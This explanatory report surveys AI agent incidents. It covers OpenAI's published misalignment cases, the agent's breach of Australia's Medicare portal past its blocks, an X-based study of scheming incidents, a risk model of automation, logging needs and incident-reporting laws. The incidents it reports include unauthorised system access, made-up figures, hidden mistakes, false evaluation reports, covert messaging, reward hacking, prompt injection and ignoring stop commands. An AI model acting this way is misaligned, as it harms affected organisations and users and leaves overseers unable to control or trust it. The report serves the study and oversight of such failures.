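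In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had full access to the model. The company's best guess was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

Training can also encourage misbehaviour. An agent attempts many tasks, a grading program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader misses cheating, the cheating earns a reward. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks this may be why OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

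An agent can behave well in tests and badly in a new setting. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short tests may miss behaviour that appears only in long tasks, or when the model has tools or conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) acknowledges that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

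### The cases OpenAI published

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports on what it calls misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists the first six reports. By 16 October Forlini counted 19 on the company's disclosure page. The table describes six of the 19.

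| What the model was doing | What it did without permission |
|---|---|
| Looking up earnings figures for a California county | Used an access key it had found online, then made up the figures |
| Listing large lakes | Found the right answer, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a web page |
| Summarising its own work during training | Added instructions to hide mistakes from the user |
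| Completing a test task | Paid with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it |
| Researching a question | Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website |
| Grading an evaluation | Tried to upload false reports of what it had found |

OpenAI often learned of such events late. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until Hugging Face told it weeks afterwards. OpenAI then searched its records of past training and evaluation runs and found more incidents. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but that may partly reflect which runs it has searched most thoroughly.

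Critics had also accused OpenAI of keeping quiet about its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company said nothing about it for weeks. OpenAI's stated reason for publishing is that people outside the company need evidence they can examine when they decide how fast AI development should go.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may include the most serious ones, have no deadline.

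In its reports, OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety. This is sensible if the aim is to help other researchers, but it means the reports cannot be used to measure how often failures happen. A failure that happens every day may get only one report, as in Yampolskiy's list of first occurrences. For example, one of the 19 reports covers 27 separate summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. OpenAI warns that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

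### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The website offered statistics to researchers, and when it blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way past the restrictions.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

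| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a vulnerability | 88 |
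| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard by about this date | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI emailed its notice of the breach to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Albanese complained about the delay and the form of the notice. But the Australian government was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to his office.

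The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved the data to a more secure system.

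Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles also said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. One of the sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The documents released later describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute, so "entirely normal" seems too generous.

Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said an investigation would look into why government systems had missed it. The breach became public only because OpenAI searched its own records, recognised what it had found and told the agency.

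### Reports from other developers

Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Meta has also reported that its models broke into real systems in tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also names the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and says that all three companies reported their incidents months late.

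Like disengagement counts for driverless cars, these numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because a company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. The companies also have no common standard for what to disclose.

Outside testers can supply cases that don't depend on a developer's willingness to publish. OpenAI describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents had permission to attack only certain simulated networks. The institute identified 19 events. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved another company's models. Comparing these counts is fair only if each company's models had a similar number of attempts.

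### Incidents that users posted on X

Customers see failures that developers may miss. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such failures on the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They focused on scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend, but also included behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to instructions.

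The search worked in four steps:

1. A program collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and had an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5, meaning that scheming or something related was more plausible than an ordinary mistake.
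4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and were left with 698 incidents.

About three quarters of the incidents scored 5. One scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, a volunteer who maintained a popular programming library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, though one agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work.

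The scoring may have let in many false cases. The researchers checked it on 52 posts, where the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to measure rare mistakes. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect result could hide an error rate of about 6%. If the model wrongly accepted one post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be mistakes. Screenshots can also be faked, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

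The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Scoring mistakes don't easily explain this, because they should have grown roughly in line with the number of posts scored, which rose only 1.7-fold. Wider use of agents is a more likely explanation. Several companies released new agents during those months, and the popular open-source agent OpenClaw appeared in November. If use grew fivefold, the number of incidents per use did not rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, changed reporting habits, greater capability or a stronger tendency to misbehave could each have contributed.

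The researchers also expect that they missed many events. Confidentiality rules may prevent professionals from sharing screenshots, less technical users may not recognise what they have seen, and many people never post about such things. The most successful deceptions would also be missing because users would not have noticed them. The researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than in their data, but that only developers' internal monitoring could show by how much.

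### Separating failure from harm

Whether an agent's mistake does harm depends partly on whether a person can stop it in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* therefore splits the expected loss from each decision into three factors:

**expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average cost of the harm.**

The middle factor depends on the level of automation, which ranges from 0 to 1. The level is higher when the system makes decisions on its own, when people can't easily override it, or when they are slow to notice failures.

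In the paper's example, a lender uses AI to process 1,000 loan applications a month. The system makes a mistake in 3% of them, and each harmful mistake costs $50,000.

| | System decides alone | People review larger loans |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful mistakes per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

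If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender still saves $950,000. Halving the system's error rate without adding reviewers would save only about $640,000.

These percentages are invented, and human review may work less well than they imply. Someone who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day may stop reading them, as Therac-25 operators learned to ignore the machine's error messages. In the formula, the chance of failure also doesn't depend on the level of automation, although engineers may test a system more carefully if it will act alone. The formula leaves out harm from systems that work as intended, such as the app that students in Almendralejo used to make fake nude pictures.

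The paper's real example is less convincing. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release reactivated old code. The paper treats this one loss as the average and calculates a 98% chance of failure per release. But a firm with one failure in every 1,000 releases could have had the same loss.

Real logs miss some failures. Manski's method can show whether the missing cases would change the comparison, by assuming first that none of them caused harm and then that all of them did. If the lender's logs miss a quarter of all mistakes, the share of mistakes that cause harm could be anywhere from 11% to 36% under human review, and from 64% to 89% when the system decides alone.

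The two ranges don't overlap, so harm follows a mistake less often under human review, whatever happened in the missing cases. They would begin to overlap if about 41% of mistakes were missing from the logs. A company with good logs may keep the missing share below that, but a public database of AI incidents almost certainly can't.

### Missing logs and system details

Published accounts rarely contain enough information to explain why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says that investigators need:

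- activity logs, with the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions and their times
- the exact version of the model, how its developer trained it and what had changed recently
- details of its tools, including what they allowed it to do and how it got access to them.

Even the logs may not show why an agent acted as it did, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its behaviour. Investigators may therefore need to rerun the same version of the system under the same conditions.

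In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices of the flaw did not give enough detail to show whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and followed the email's anyway. These two faults could need different repairs.

Companies may also delete the evidence. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened. If a customer's agent had caused a similar breach, a company with a 30-day limit could have deleted the logs before anyone looked. Longer storage reduces privacy, so the paper recommends it mainly for riskier uses, such as agents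 with access to users' accounts.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths and injuries caused by losing control of a model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

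New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, developers would also report the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. These details are much closer to what investigators need than those in a news story.

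The Medicare breach, like most of the cases OpenAI has published, would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident in California, because it injured nobody and did little damage. The public will therefore still learn of such near misses mainly when developers choose to disclose them. Even for serious incidents, the deadlines depend on the developer discovering the event and recognising that it qualifies, as with medical devices. A 15-day limit that starts at discovery would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach, but it would have roughly halved the 29 days or more the company then waited before telling Australia.
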